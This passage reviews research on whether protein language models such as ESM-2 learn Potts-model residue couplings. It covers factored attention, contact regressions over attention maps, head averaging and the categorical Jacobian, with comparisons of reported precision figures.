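In an ordinary attention head, the queries, keys and values all depend on both the amino acid and its position in the chain. Bhattacharya and colleagues separate the two in what they call factored attention. Queries and keys depend only on position, so the attention map A is the same for every sequence in the family. Values depend only on the amino acid, so the value matrix becomes a table V(a, b) with one entry for each pair of amino acids.

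If position j holds amino acid b, a head then adds Aᵢⱼ V(a, b) to the score for amino acid a at position i. In the Potts formula above, the corresponding term is Jᵢⱼ(a, b). A layer with H heads is therefore a Potts model whose couplings are

Jᵢⱼ(a, b) = Σₕ Aʰᵢⱼ Vʰ(a, b), with Aʰ = symm( softmax( Qʰ Kʰᵀ ) ).

Here h indexes the heads. For each of the L positions, Qʰ contains a query and Kʰ contains a key, each with d numbers. The function symm averages a table with its transpose, so that i–j and j–i have the same weight.

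Each head can describe one kind of interaction. For example, a head's value matrix might encode the attraction between opposite charges, and its attention map would indicate the pairs of positions where this attraction occurs. A Potts model has to learn the same preference separately for every such pair. The softmax also suits proteins because it limits how many weights in a row can be large, and most residues touch few others. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 80 per cent of residues in 15,051 protein structures had four or fewer contacts.

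For a protein of length L and an alphabet of 20 letters, a Potts model has 400 L(L − 1)/2 couplings, which grow roughly with the square of L. Factored attention has H(2Ld + 400) parameters, which grow linearly with L. With H = 256 heads and d = 32, factored attention needs 6.7 million parameters for a protein of 400 residues, compared with 31.9 million for the Potts model. For a protein of 60 residues, the same settings need 1.1 million parameters, more than the Potts model's 0.7 million, so short proteins call for fewer or smaller heads. Across all 748 families in the study, factored attention used 3.2 billion parameters and the Potts models used 12 billion.

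With enough heads, factored attention can reproduce any Potts model. Each pair of positions gets its own head, in which the two positions put nearly all their weight on each other and every other position puts its weight on itself. The weights on the diagonal don't enter the energy, so the head affects only that pair, and its value matrix can be the pair's table of couplings. This construction takes L(L − 1)/2 heads, so it has no fewer parameters than the Potts model. Any saving in parameters depends on many pairs having similar tables.

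### How well a single layer predicts contacts

Real families allow a good deal of sharing. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 748 alignments and scored pairs at least 6 positions apart. The median precision at L was 0.46 for factored attention with 256 heads and 0.47 for Potts models. For the top L/5 contacts, 128 heads were enough to match the Potts models. In one family, four heads found nearly the same top L/5 contacts with a 300th of the parameters. However, training took about 10,000 steps instead of 100, and the top L contacts were clearly worse.

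Bhattacharya and colleagues also froze the value matrices learned on that one family and trained only the queries and keys for the other 747. Precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six families. They conclude that one set of amino acid features can serve very different proteins. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but 256 value matrices can be combined into many others, so frozen random matrices would be a useful comparison.

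For both kinds of model, training with pseudolikelihood gave slightly higher precision than masking several positions together. One would expect this if masking intermediate positions introduces some indirect correlations.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* that a single factored attention layer predicts a masked letter by the same formula as a Potts model, and that training it to do so is equivalent to fitting the Potts model by pseudolikelihood. With unlimited data, the layer therefore recovers the true couplings. Their Potts model is restricted to couplings formed by multiplying one table of positions by one table of letters, which corresponds to a single attention head.

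In *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, Caredda and Pagnani (2025) tested factored attention as a replacement for the pseudolikelihood Potts model on nine protein families. They used 128 heads and chose d so that the attention model had about a fifth as many parameters as the Potts model. The last two columns give precision at L.

| Family | Length | Potts parameters | Attention parameters | Potts precision | Attention precision |
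|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunitz domain | 53 | 609,000 | 124,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RNA-binding domain (DSRM) | 67 | 976,000 | 194,000 | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| RNA recognition motif | 70 | 1,066,000 | 218,000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| PDZ domain | 82 | 1,466,000 | 287,000 | 0.939 | 0.878 |
| Lumazine-binding domain | 87 | 1,652,000 | 324,000 | 0.908 | 0.896 |
| PH domain | 105 | 2,410,000 | 487,000 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
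| Response regulator | 112 | 2,744,000 | 544,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Catalytic domain (PF00763) | 116 | 2,944,000 | 591,000 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Beta-lactamase | 202 | 8,957,000 | 1,815,000 | 0.965 | 0.935 |

The averages are 0.960 and 0.948. The two families with the largest drops, the PDZ domain and beta-lactamase, have the fewest distinct sequences. All these figures are far above the larger study's medians of about 0.46, partly because Caredda and Pagnani count two residues as touching when any of their non-hydrogen atoms come within 8 ångströms, a looser definition than one based on Cβ atoms. They also chose only nine families, most with large alignments.

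The attention model is harder to train because its likelihood has many local optima, so Caredda and Pagnani trained it 20 times from random starting points and kept the highest score for each pair. Adding parameters eventually made contact prediction worse, and it was noticeably worse when the attention model was as large as the Potts model. With the total number of parameters fixed, using more but smaller heads made little difference above about ten heads.

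They then dropped the value matrices and scored each pair by its attention summed over the heads. These scores predicted contacts about as well as the Frobenius norm did, with each better on some families. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because two heads can give the pair i–j equal weight but have opposite value matrices. Their contributions then cancel and the coupling is zero, while the summed attention is high. In these nine families such cancellation evidently wasn't common enough to matter, which gives some support to looking for contacts in attention maps without considering the values.

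### From one layer to a trained transformer

These results show that attention can represent couplings, but not that ESM-2 represents them this way. Factored attention needs an alignment so that position 21 corresponds to the same site in every sequence. ESM-2 receives single sequences from all families. Position 21 may be in a helix of one protein and a strand of another, so no fixed map of positions can represent the contacts of both. ESM-2 therefore has to compute its attention weights from the residues themselves, which factored attention does not do.

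A single attention layer doesn't seem to be enough to find contacts in a single sequence. Bhattacharya and colleagues also trained ordinary single-layer attention, whose weights do depend on the sequence. It was worse than factored attention at every alignment depth, and much worse still on unaligned sequences. ProtBERT-BFD, a pretrained model with 30 layers, reached a median precision of 0.48 on the same 748 families without alignments. A language model's ability to find contacts in a single sequence therefore probably depends on its many layers, its much larger training set, or both.

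Adding layers makes the couplings harder to locate. Rende and colleagues generated 3,000 sequences of 20 letters from a Potts model with known interactions, then trained several networks to fill in masked letters. Factored attention recovered the interactions perfectly, while an ordinary one-layer transformer recovered them only in part. A three-layer transformer predicted better, but there was no longer a straightforward way to collapse its layers into a single attention map. A network can therefore predict well without having an attention map that equals the pairwise couplings, even when those couplings are all there is to learn.

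A deep network may also learn interactions among more than two residues. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) showed in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* that n stacked layers of factored attention, with the values squared between layers, can express interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 positions. That is two positions for one layer, three for two layers, and five for three layers. They trained such networks on artificial sequences in which letters interacted in groups of four. One layer learned only the best approximation by pairs, two layers learned the best approximation by threes, and three layers learned the full pattern. The formula holds for this design, which differs from ESM-2's, but ESM-2 also has up to 48 layers in which to combine residues.

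Cocco and colleagues describe experiments in which Ranganathan and coworkers made artificial proteins by shuffling an alignment. A substantial fraction of the new proteins worked when the shuffling left the statistics of single columns and of pairs of columns nearly unchanged, but none worked when it preserved only the single-column statistics. Many working proteins could thus be specified without statistics on larger groups of residues, so a language model could capture much of what makes a protein work from pairwise couplings alone, wherever in the network it stores them.

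## Reading contacts from attention maps

The most direct way to look for couplings in a trained transformer is to compare its attention maps with known protein structures. A researcher runs proteins through the network and checks whether the large attention weights fall on pairs of residues that touch. These comparisons led to the contact regression.

### The share of attention that falls on contacts

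Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, studied five protein language models that predate ESM-1b. For each attention head, they took all pairs of positions with a weight above 0.3 and calculated how many of those pairs were contacts:

share = (pairs with a weight above 0.3 that are contacts) / (all pairs with a weight above 0.3).

Both counts cover 5,000 proteins, and two positions are in contact if they are within 8 ångströms of each other and at least 6 positions apart in the sequence. The attention weights in a row sum to 1, so at most three positions per row can pass the threshold. Vig and colleagues ignored heads with fewer than 100 pairs that pass the threshold across all the proteins.

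Only 1.3 per cent of all residue pairs are contacts, but Vig and colleagues found that contacts made up 44.5 to 63.2 per cent of the pairs that the best head in each model attended to strongly. These heads were in the deepest layers. ProtBERT-BFD, which was trained on the most sequences, had the highest share. Neither an untrained network nor one trained on shuffled sequences gave any pair a weight above 0.3, so strong attention to particular residues comes from training on real proteins.

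The 1.3 per cent baseline is slightly low, because contacts are more common between residues that are fairly close in the chain. A head that always attended a fixed short distance ahead could also beat it, though it would be very unlikely to reach 63 per cent.

The share also does not account for the contacts that a head misses. In the 12-layer TAPE model, the best head's share was 44.7 per cent, yet when Rao and colleagues combined all of that model's heads, long-range P@L/2 was only 0.14. The two figures are compatible because Vig and colleagues counted only the pairs with strong attention, however few there were, and included contacts as close as 6 positions apart, while long-range P@L/2 requires L/2 distant pairs from every protein.

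### From 660 maps to one contact map

Rao and colleagues turned the maps into a contact predictor. For ESM-1b, it works like this:

1. Run the sequence through the model once and keep the attention maps of all 660 heads.
2. Make each map symmetric, so that the pair i–j has a single value.
3. Apply the average product correction to each map separately.
4. For each pair of positions, combine its 660 corrected values into a probability:

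P(i and j are in contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σₕ βₕ aʰᵢⱼ)).

In this formula, called the contact regression, aʰᵢⱼ is the corrected value from head h, βₕ is the weight of that head, and β₀ is a constant. Suppose that only two heads have non-zero weights, 10 and 5, and that β₀ is −4. A pair with values of 0.4 and 0.2 in those heads' maps has a sum of −4 + 4 + 1 = 1, which gives a contact probability of 0.73. A pair with zero in both maps has a probability of 0.02.

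Rao and colleagues fitted the 661 numbers to the known contact maps of 20 proteins, leaving out pairs fewer than 6 positions apart. They kept the language model fixed. The fit includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets a head's weight to exactly zero if the head improves the fit too little. In the final regression, 102 of the 660 heads had non-zero weights. They used another 20 proteins to choose settings such as the penalty's strength, and left 14,842 for testing.

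The regression treats each pair in isolation, without receiving the amino acids, their positions in the chain or the values of neighbouring pairs. It therefore can't learn, for instance, that two strands side by side produce a line of contacts. Any such lines in its output were already in the attention maps.

### ESM-1b and Potts models in 2020

Rao and colleagues compared the result with Gremlin, a program that fits a Potts model to each family by pseudolikelihood. They ran Gremlin on two sets of alignments, one built from ESM-1b's training sequences and the other from a larger database, supplemented with sequences from environmental samples where a family had few members.

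| Method | Long-range P@L/2 |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, ESM-1b's training sequences | 0.431 |
| Gremlin, richer alignments | 0.522 |
| TAPE, regression | 0.140 |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, regression | 0.167 |
| ESM-1 with 12 layers, regression | 0.305 |
| ESM-1 with 34 layers, regression | 0.446 |
| ProtBERT-BFD, regression | 0.450 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 0.381 |
| ESM-1b, average of five heads | 0.452 |
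| ESM-1b, average of ten heads | 0.494 |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to one protein | 0.506 |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to 20 proteins | 0.533 |

In 2020, a language model given a single sequence could match a specialised method given a whole alignment, though newer models have since surpassed these scores. When both methods learned from the same sequences, ESM-1b was ahead by ten points. When the specialised method used the richer alignments, the lead was one point, and ESM-1b had the higher long-range precision at L on 55 per cent of the proteins. Size alone doesn't explain ESM-1b's performance, since the 34-layer ESM-1 has slightly more parameters but scores lower. The two models differ in training settings and architectural details.

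ESM-1b's advantage at long range was clearest for proteins whose alignments had fewer than about 1,000 sequences. A Potts model has to estimate its couplings from one family, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every family and can apply what it learned from other families to a small one. ESM-1b also did better on families with more than 16,000 sequences, where Gremlin stops improving.

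Long-range precision at L also rose linearly during training as perplexity fell, meaning as the models got better at filling in amino acids. Both would improve during training even if neither depended on the other, so this trend alone is weak evidence that they are linked. Stronger evidence comes from comparing model sizes. The 12-layer and 34-layer versions of ESM-1 had the same precision at the same perplexity. One would expect this if a model needs the couplings to predict residues well, although two models are a small sample.

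Unlike a Potts model, ESM-1b can give different contact maps for different members of a protein family. Rao and colleagues found that its precision varied considerably with the family member used as input, and that averaging the predictions for 64 members raised P@L/2 from 0.533 to 0.551. They also inserted runs of alanine, a small amino acid, into 1,000 proteins. Precision held up until they added more than 256 alanines at either end or 64 in the middle. ESM-1b's maps evidently follow the residues when they shift along the chain, which the fixed maps of factored attention could not do.

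### Whether the regression finds contacts or learns them

The regression is trained on known structures, but it scores almost as well with one training protein as with twenty, which suggests that it adds little information to what the attention maps already contain. Other results from Rao and colleagues support this.

The same regression scores only 0.140 on TAPE's attention maps, so it can't produce contacts from just any set of maps. It can also be trained without structures. Rao and colleagues fitted Potts models to 20 alignments, labelled the L strongest couplings in each as contacts, and trained the regression on those labels. Long-range P@L/2 was 0.513, only two points lower than with real structures.

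Another readout, from Rives and colleagues, predicts contacts from the model's final vectors instead of its attention maps. Rao and colleagues compared the two methods on 15 difficult CASP targets. With 20 training proteins, the regression on attention maps had a long-range precision at L of 0.186, and the readout from vectors had 0.112. With 14,257 training proteins, the precision of the readout from vectors rose to 0.201. The vectors therefore contain contact information too, but a readout needs many examples to learn how to compare two vectors, while an attention map already contains the result of such a comparison.

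The score of 0.506 with one training protein is less impressive than it looks, because a single protein supplies many training examples. A protein of 200 residues has 18,915 pairs at least 6 positions apart, which is plenty of data to fit 661 parameters. The score also depends on which protein is used. When Rao and colleagues fitted 100 regressions to one random protein each, precision at L had a median of 0.384 and a standard deviation of 0.089. With 20 proteins, the standard deviation fell to 0.003.

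Some labels are still needed to choose the heads, because someone who didn't know which heads to read would recover only a fraction of the contacts in the maps. Thorstenson tested this with the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on 29 recent proteins that are harder than the usual test set. Averaging all 660 maps gave a long-range P@L/2 of 0.163, averaging those from the last 30 per cent of layers gave 0.303, and averaging ten heads chosen with labels gave 0.459.

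### Averaging a few heads

If the labels are mainly needed to choose heads, a readout should work without fitted weights. Thorstenson's method scores each head's map on ten labelled proteins, takes the best K heads and averages their maps with equal weights. Thorstenson proposed it as a faster alternative to substituting amino acids, and it was also more accurate for most models. On 200 proteins, averaging the maps of ten heads in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 gave a long-range P@L/2 of 0.762, compared with 0.678 for the best single head.

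The details of the method have little effect on accuracy. Choosing the ten heads with only three labelled proteins gives nearly the same set as choosing them with 50, and the resulting average is just as accurate. Thorstenson tried nine other ways of combining the maps, such as taking the highest value for each pair, but the plain average was the best or within 0.003 of the best in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average product correction, which is very useful for Potts models, made almost no difference. Thorstenson suggests that training has already removed most of the background from these maps. Part of the reason may also be that every row of an attention map sums to 1, which leaves less variation between rows to correct.

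Thorstenson also compared the average with a regression, giving each method 50 labelled proteins. On the 29 recent proteins, the average scored 0.459 and the regression 0.457, a difference well within the margin of error. The regression used 592 of the 660 heads with a weak penalty and 54 with a strong one, yet precision changed by only about 0.01. The number of heads with non-zero weights therefore depends largely on the penalty and is a poor estimate of how many heads carry information about contacts. The same applies to the count of 102 heads for ESM-1b.

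Rao and colleagues' regression scored 0.533, higher than the 0.494 for their unweighted average of ten heads. Thorstenson mistakenly writes that they had already found the average to be better, perhaps because it did beat the regressions for all the other language models in their study.

The two studies also chose heads differently, which could explain why the average performed worse in one and equally well in the other. Rao and colleagues took the heads with the largest regression weights. A head can have a large weight because it complements the others, even if its own map is mediocre. Thorstenson chose heads whose maps score well on their own.

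### One dominant head or many

Averaging helps when several heads have good maps with different errors. If one head is much better than the rest, averaging it with the others makes the predictions worse. To measure how much one head dominates, Thorstenson took the head with the best overall score and counted how often it was also the best head for a single protein. The table gives the results for ESM-2. Precision is long-range P@L/2 on the same 200 proteins.

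| ESM-2 model | Heads | Proteins on which the top head is best | Precision, top head | Precision, average of ten | Best number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 120 | 69% | 0.249 | 0.211 | 3 |
| 35 million | 240 | 82% | 0.455 | 0.483 | 7 |
| 150 million | 600 | 83% | 0.626 | 0.667 | 20 |
| 650 million | 660 | 45% | 0.678 | 0.762 | 7 or 10 |
| 3 billion | 1,440 | 79% | 0.722 | 0.790 | 10 |

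Thorstenson divides models into those with one dominant head, where averaging at most three heads works best, and those that spread the contact signal across heads, where averaging seven to ten works best. The smallest ESM-2 has a dominant head, while the 650-million-parameter version spreads the signal. Both were trained on the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine how the signal is distributed.

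The other three sizes don't fit this division. Each has a head that is best for about four-fifths of proteins, yet averaging 7 to 20 heads works better than using one. Thorstenson discusses only the 3-billion-parameter model as an exception. The measure probably fails because it counts how often a head comes first but not by how much. A head that is always a close second would never be counted, but its map would still be worth including in the average. Model size also complicates the comparison, since ten heads are a twelfth of the heads in the smallest model and less than 2 per cent of those in the 650-million-parameter one.

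In the 650-million-parameter model, which most interpretability studies use, the heads that attend to contacts are mostly in the last few layers. Vig and colleagues found a similar pattern in TAPE when they trained simple classifiers to predict contacts from each layer. The attention maps contained contact information mainly in the last one or two layers, while the vectors at each position built it up gradually over many layers. Attention weights are computed from those vectors, so a clear contact map late in the network results from earlier steps that the map doesn't show.

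### Other information in attention maps

Attention weights correlate with many properties besides contacts. In TAPE, Vig and colleagues found one head that directs 98 per cent of its strong attention to the amino acid proline and another that does the same for glycine. A head in layer 11 directs 83 per cent to cysteine, 64 per cent to residues that the cell chemically modifies after building the chain, and about half to binding sites. These shares total far more than 100 per cent, so the categories must overlap. The head may respond only to cysteine and match the other two labels because cysteines are common at such sites, but the percentages alone can't confirm this.

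Contacts raise the same problem, since a head may respond to something that usually accompanies them. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, ESM-1b predicted a band of contacts between residues about 30 positions apart in CTCF, a protein made of repeated units. These contacts don't exist in the structure. Gremlin, a coevolution method, predicted the same band and several more. Coevolution methods are known to make this error on repeat proteins, so ESM-1b's attention maps probably contain some of the same misleading correlations.

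Some heads are useful to the regression because they attend to pairs that don't touch. When Rao and colleagues fitted separate regressions for contacts at different ranges, one head had a large positive weight for contacts 3 to 5 positions apart and a large negative weight for long-range contacts. Attention between nearby residues can also be used to predict secondary structure. A classifier trained on the attention maps of 100 proteins labelled residues as helix, strand or neither with 79.3 per cent accuracy.

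MSA Transformer, which takes a whole alignment as input, uses row attention to connect positions within a sequence and column attention to connect different sequences at the same position. Combinations of the row-attention maps predict contacts. Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) examined whether column attention reflects how closely the sequences are related, in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*. They averaged each column-attention head over all positions and, for each of 15 families, fitted a regression to predict the fraction of positions at which two sequences differ. These regressions explained between 84 and 99 per cent of the variance on held-out sequences. A single regression for all families was less accurate but far better than one fitted to an untrained network.

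Shared ancestry complicates contact prediction because it also produces correlated columns. Lupo and colleagues tested how much this affects each method by generating artificial alignments from Potts models, so that the true couplings were known. They drew some sequences independently and evolved others along a family tree. The score is the chance that a strongly coupled pair ranks above another pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

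| Method | Independent sequences | Sequences from a family tree |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The Potts model was more accurate on independent sequences, as expected, since a Potts model generated the data. Shared ancestry reduced its accuracy much more than MSA Transformer's, and MSA Transformer then did better. Lupo and colleagues also found that MSA Transformer tended to predict contacts that were present in the real structure but partly lost in the artificial alignments. They suggest that it may have learned what contact maps typically look like. If so, some of its predicted contacts come from general knowledge of protein shapes instead of correlations in the alignment. ESM-2 has no column attention, so these results don't show whether or where it separates ancestry from contacts.

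### Whether the network uses the contacts

Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative. Their caution reflects a dispute about text models, which Kadem and Zheng review in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could lead to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that removing heavily attended words often had little effect, while removing words with little attention sometimes had a large one. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does. An attention map that resembles a contact map is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the network and measuring the effect.

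An attention map doesn't show how much one position affects another, because it leaves out the value vectors. If position 21 attends to position 55 with a weight of 0.8 but the value vector at 55 is close to zero, almost no information moves from 55 to 21. Even a large value vector has no effect on the output if later layers don't use it.

Jedryszek and Crook's study of how the smallest ESM-2 predicts the first residue gives an example of a suitable test. They set the output of individual heads to zero and measured how the prediction changed. They could do this at every position or only at the masked one, which distinguishes a head whose output directly affects the prediction from one whose output matters at other positions. An equivalent test for contacts would zero the heads whose attention maps show contacts and check whether the model gets worse at filling in residues that have distant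 contacts. Rescoring the contact map wouldn't be enough, because zeroing a head's output leaves its own attention map unchanged, and the regression would still find contacts there.

Such a test can also miss heads that matter. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, even though removing both seriously harms performance. Several heads in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 have similar contact maps, so a researcher would need to remove them as a group.

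*RumiFold* (2026) reports a removal test of this kind on Qwen, a text model that had no pretraining on proteins but was then trained to output protein structures. After this training, 39 heads had maps in which a touching pair outranked a non-touching pair more than 85 per cent of the time. Removing the four best of these heads lowered the accuracy of the predicted structures by 0.16 on lDDT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well distances between nearby atoms match the real ones. Removing four random heads did not lower accuracy.

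For larger groups of 32 or more heads, however, removing those with the lowest contact scores did at least as much damage as removing those with the highest. The contact score therefore identified a few heads that the model depends on but missed many others. RumiFold was also trained on known structures, which directly encouraged it to use contacts. ESM-2 was trained only to fill in amino acids, so its contact-bearing heads need to be tested separately.

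## Substituting amino acids and measuring the response

An attention weight shows where a head draws information from, but not whether that information changes the model's predictions. A more direct check is to substitute the residue at one position and measure how much the predictions at all other positions change. Zhang and colleagues turned this check into a contact predictor, the categorical Jacobian. They wanted to know what ESM-2 learns just from filling in amino acids, so they needed a readout that has no fitted weights and uses no known structures, unlike the contact regression.

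### From substitutions to a contact map

The method processes one protein at a time:

1. Run the original sequence x through the model and store the logits, the 20 scores that the model gives the possible amino acids at each position.
2. Put amino acid a at position i, run the model again and subtract the stored logits from the new ones.
3. Repeat this for every amino acid at every position.
4. Centre the results, so that each 20 by 20 table has rows and columns that sum to zero, and average the table for i–j with the one for j–i.
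5. Reduce each table to a single number with the Frobenius norm and apply the average product correction, as for a Potts model.

The result of steps 2 and 3 is

R[i, a, j, b] = logitⱼ(b | x with a at position i) − logitⱼ(b | x),

which is the change in the score of amino acid b at position j when a replaces the residue at position i. For a protein of 300 residues, R has 300 × 20 × 300 × 20 = 36 million entries.

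Putting a residue's own amino acid back changes nothing, so each position needs only 19 substitutions. Thorstenson points out that a protein of L residues therefore takes 19L + 1 passes through the model, or 5,701 for 300 residues. An older approach changes two residues at once and subtracts the effects of changing each one alone. A 300-residue protein has about 16 million double mutants, and Zhang and colleagues found that single substitutions were enough.

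Nothing is masked during these runs, so the language model receives the residue at position j while scoring that position, whereas a Potts model's prediction for j never uses that residue. Masking j would remove this difference but would require a separate set of runs for each position.

### Why a Potts model returns its own couplings

Zhang and colleagues chose this procedure partly because, when applied to a Potts model, it gives back the model's couplings exactly. In a Potts model, the logit of amino acid b at position j is

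hⱼ(b) + Σₖ Jₖⱼ(xₖ, b), summed over all other positions k,

apart from a constant that is the same for every b. Replacing the residue xᵢ with a changes only the term for k = i. The field hⱼ(b) and all the other couplings cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

R[i, a, j, b] = Jᵢⱼ(a, b) − Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, b).

The last term doesn't depend on a, so subtracting the average over a removes it. Subtracting the average over b removes the constant, which leaves the table of couplings in the centred form that the Frobenius norm requires.

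In one example, positions 21 and 55 of the 60-residue protein can hold only lysine (K), glutamate (E) or alanine (A). Their coupling is +1 for opposite charges, −1 for equal charges and 0 for any pair with alanine. Position 21 holds lysine.

| Residue placed at 21 | Change in the logits of K, E, A at 55 | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| K (original) | 0, 0, 0 | −1, +1, 0 |
| E | +2, −2, 0 | +1, −1, 0 |
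| A | +1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The average change is +1 for K, −1 for E and 0 for A. Subtracting these averages gives the last column, which matches the couplings. If position 21 had held glutamate, the middle column would be different but the last column would be the same. For a Potts model, the procedure gives the same couplings whatever sequence it starts from.

### Why the substitution has to be complete

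In calculus, a Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which describe the response to very small changes. Small changes are possible here because the network's input represents each residue by 20 numbers, with a 1 for the amino acid present and a 0 for each other amino acid. One could raise the number for glutamate from 0 to 0.01 and divide the change in the logits by 0.01. In a Potts model the logits are linear in these numbers, so every step size gives the same result.

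In ESM-2, small steps barely changed the output. Zhang and colleagues found that the contact maps became more accurate as the step grew, and that switching to a different amino acid gave the best accuracy in a comparison on 383 proteins. They call the method "categorical" because it changes the residue's category.

They don't explain why small steps fail. A likely reason is that the network's response is far from linear. Suppose a residue with a share t of glutamate changed some logit by t³. A full substitution would change it by 1, but the slope estimated from a step of 0.01 would be only 0.0001. The network was also never trained on a residue that is 1 per cent glutamate, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real sequences.

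Models of DNA show the same pattern. In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (2025), Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues substituted single nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and measured how the predictions elsewhere changed. For 172 transfer RNAs from yeast, the strongest effects gave a nearly perfect map of which nucleotides pair in the folded molecule. Derivatives and masking nucleotides both gave a weaker signal than substitution.

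### Results on 1,431 proteins

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on proteins of 200 to 600 residues, each with more than 1,000 sequences in its alignment, and left out proteins with similar structures. They used the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and counted two residues as touching if their Cα atoms were less than 10 ångströms apart. The categorical Jacobian had a long-range P@L/2 of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the linear model, which inverts the covariance matrix of each alignment, and 0.87 for the contact regression.

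The Jacobian measures the model's predictions themselves. Its score of 0.80 means that, among residues far apart in the chain, the pairs in which one residue most affects the prediction for the other are mostly pairs that touch. ESM-2 therefore uses information from distant contacts when it predicts amino acids, which the regression's higher score can't establish. The Jacobian doesn't reveal which internal components carry this information.

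The regression's seven-point advantage may come from its training on known structures. It can give low weight to heads that track dependences other than contact, while the Jacobian includes every dependence between two positions.

Thorstenson describes these results differently, as precision over the top L pairs with the 650-million-parameter model and a baseline of 0.61, but the figures above come from Zhang and colleagues' own paper. Their 0.80 should therefore be compared with Thorstenson's 0.742 for the 3-billion-parameter model, measured on 200 of the same proteins. Both scores are long-range P@L/2, so most of the difference probably comes from Thorstenson's stricter definition of a contact.

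### How closely the couplings agree

Two methods can find the same contacts for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the 20 by 20 tables behind the scores. For each protein, they took the L pairs of positions that the linear model ranked highest, discarded couplings close to zero, and calculated the rank correlation between the remaining couplings and the corresponding entries of the Jacobian. The correlation was 0.61 in their illustrated example, the ribosomal protein RL29. The averages over all 1,431 proteins were about 0.4 or less, depending on the size of the model and the cutoff for small couplings.

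Agreement between the language models' couplings and the linear model's increased with model size but levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. Contact precision kept rising over that range in Facebook AI Research's tests.

The linear model's own errors could also cause the plateau. It estimates 400 couplings for every pair of positions from one alignment, where many combinations of amino acids never occur. ESM-2 gives values even for those combinations. Even a perfect set of couplings would correlate only moderately with such noisy estimates, so we can't tell from a correlation of 0.4 how far ESM-2 is from the true values. A fairer ceiling would be the correlation between two linear models fitted to separate halves of the same alignment.

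### Couplings that change with the sequence

ESM-2 differs from a Potts model in another way: its Jacobian depends heavily on the sequence at which it is calculated.

Batra and Keluskar, who renamed the amino acids of whole families, also ran a control on cytochrome c, a protein of 104 residues. They changed the same 76 positions in several ways and recalculated the Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 each time. The model kept 70 per cent of its original top L/2 contacts (counting pairs at least 12 positions apart) when they exchanged chemically similar amino acids, but only 1.3 per cent when they used random ones. The number of changes was the same, so the difference must come from which amino acids they used.

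The result doesn't hold equally for all proteins. In a small domain of protein G, the model kept only 7 per cent of its contacts even when the exchanges were between similar amino acids. The loss also occurs with the contact regression, not just the Jacobian. With the regression, renaming all twenty amino acids at random left 2.8 per cent of the contacts on average across nine proteins, and exchanging similar ones left 79 per cent.

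The unfamiliarity of the altered sequences, as Batra and Keluskar measured it, can't account for all the contacts that ESM-2 lost. They measured it by how much the alterations lowered the probability that the model gives to the residues. That probability stopped falling once they had renamed about six of the twenty amino acids, when the model still kept 35 per cent of its contacts. Renaming all twenty reduced that to 1.5 per cent.

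The Jacobian of ESM-2 is therefore best read as a set of local couplings, valid for one sequence and others much like it. This is consistent with ESM-2 having to model all protein families, since no fixed set of couplings could describe them all.

### Contacts between two proteins

The Jacobian needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can compute it for different models and compare what those models have learned. *The OMG dataset* (Cornman, West-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) introduced gLM2, a model that fills in hidden letters in long stretches of microbial genomes. Each stretch contains several neighbouring genes, with the proteins written as amino acids and the DNA between genes as nucleotides.

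In one test, researchers joined the sequences of ModB and ModC, two proteins that bind to each other, and calculated the Jacobian of the joined sequence. The Jacobian from the 650-million-parameter gLM2 showed contacts between the two proteins, close to those that a Potts model finds from an alignment, but the Jacobian from ESM-2 of the same size showed none. ESM-2 was trained on one protein at a time, so it couldn't learn which residues of different proteins change together. This difference is good evidence that the contacts come from what a model has learned, not from the procedure.

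### Measuring the response before the output

The categorical Jacobian requires a model that gives a score to every amino acid at every position. To include models without such an output, Thorstenson measured how far the substitution moves the vector at position j in the last layer:

D[i, a, j] = ‖hⱼ(x with a at position i) − hⱼ(x)‖,

where hⱼ is the vector at position j and the bars denote the length of the difference. The score for i–j is the average of D over the substituted amino acids, followed by the same corrections as before. The number of passes is unchanged.

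On the 200 proteins, this version was about as accurate as the original. Its long-range P@L/2 was 0.732 for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 (original: 0.733) and 0.746 for the 3-billion-parameter one (original: 0.742). Across proteins, the precision scores of the two versions had correlations of 0.96 and 0.95 in the two models. Within a protein, their scores for individual long-range pairs had a correlation of about 0.95 in the smaller model.

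This agreement was not guaranteed. The output step works on each position separately, so it can't create a dependence between two positions. But it can hide one, because the vector, which has 1,280 numbers in the 650-million-parameter model, could change a lot without affecting any of the 20 logits.

Thorstenson explains the agreement by treating the output step as multiplication by a matrix W. Under this simplification, a substitution that moves the vector by Δh moves the logits by WΔh, so the two versions differ only in whether they measure the length of Δh or of WΔh. Thorstenson calculated pair scores from both lengths, and their correlation was 0.985. The scores from WΔh had a lower correlation, 0.929, with the scores from the real logits. Most of the small disagreement between the two versions therefore comes from the other operations in the output step, which include a nonlinear one.

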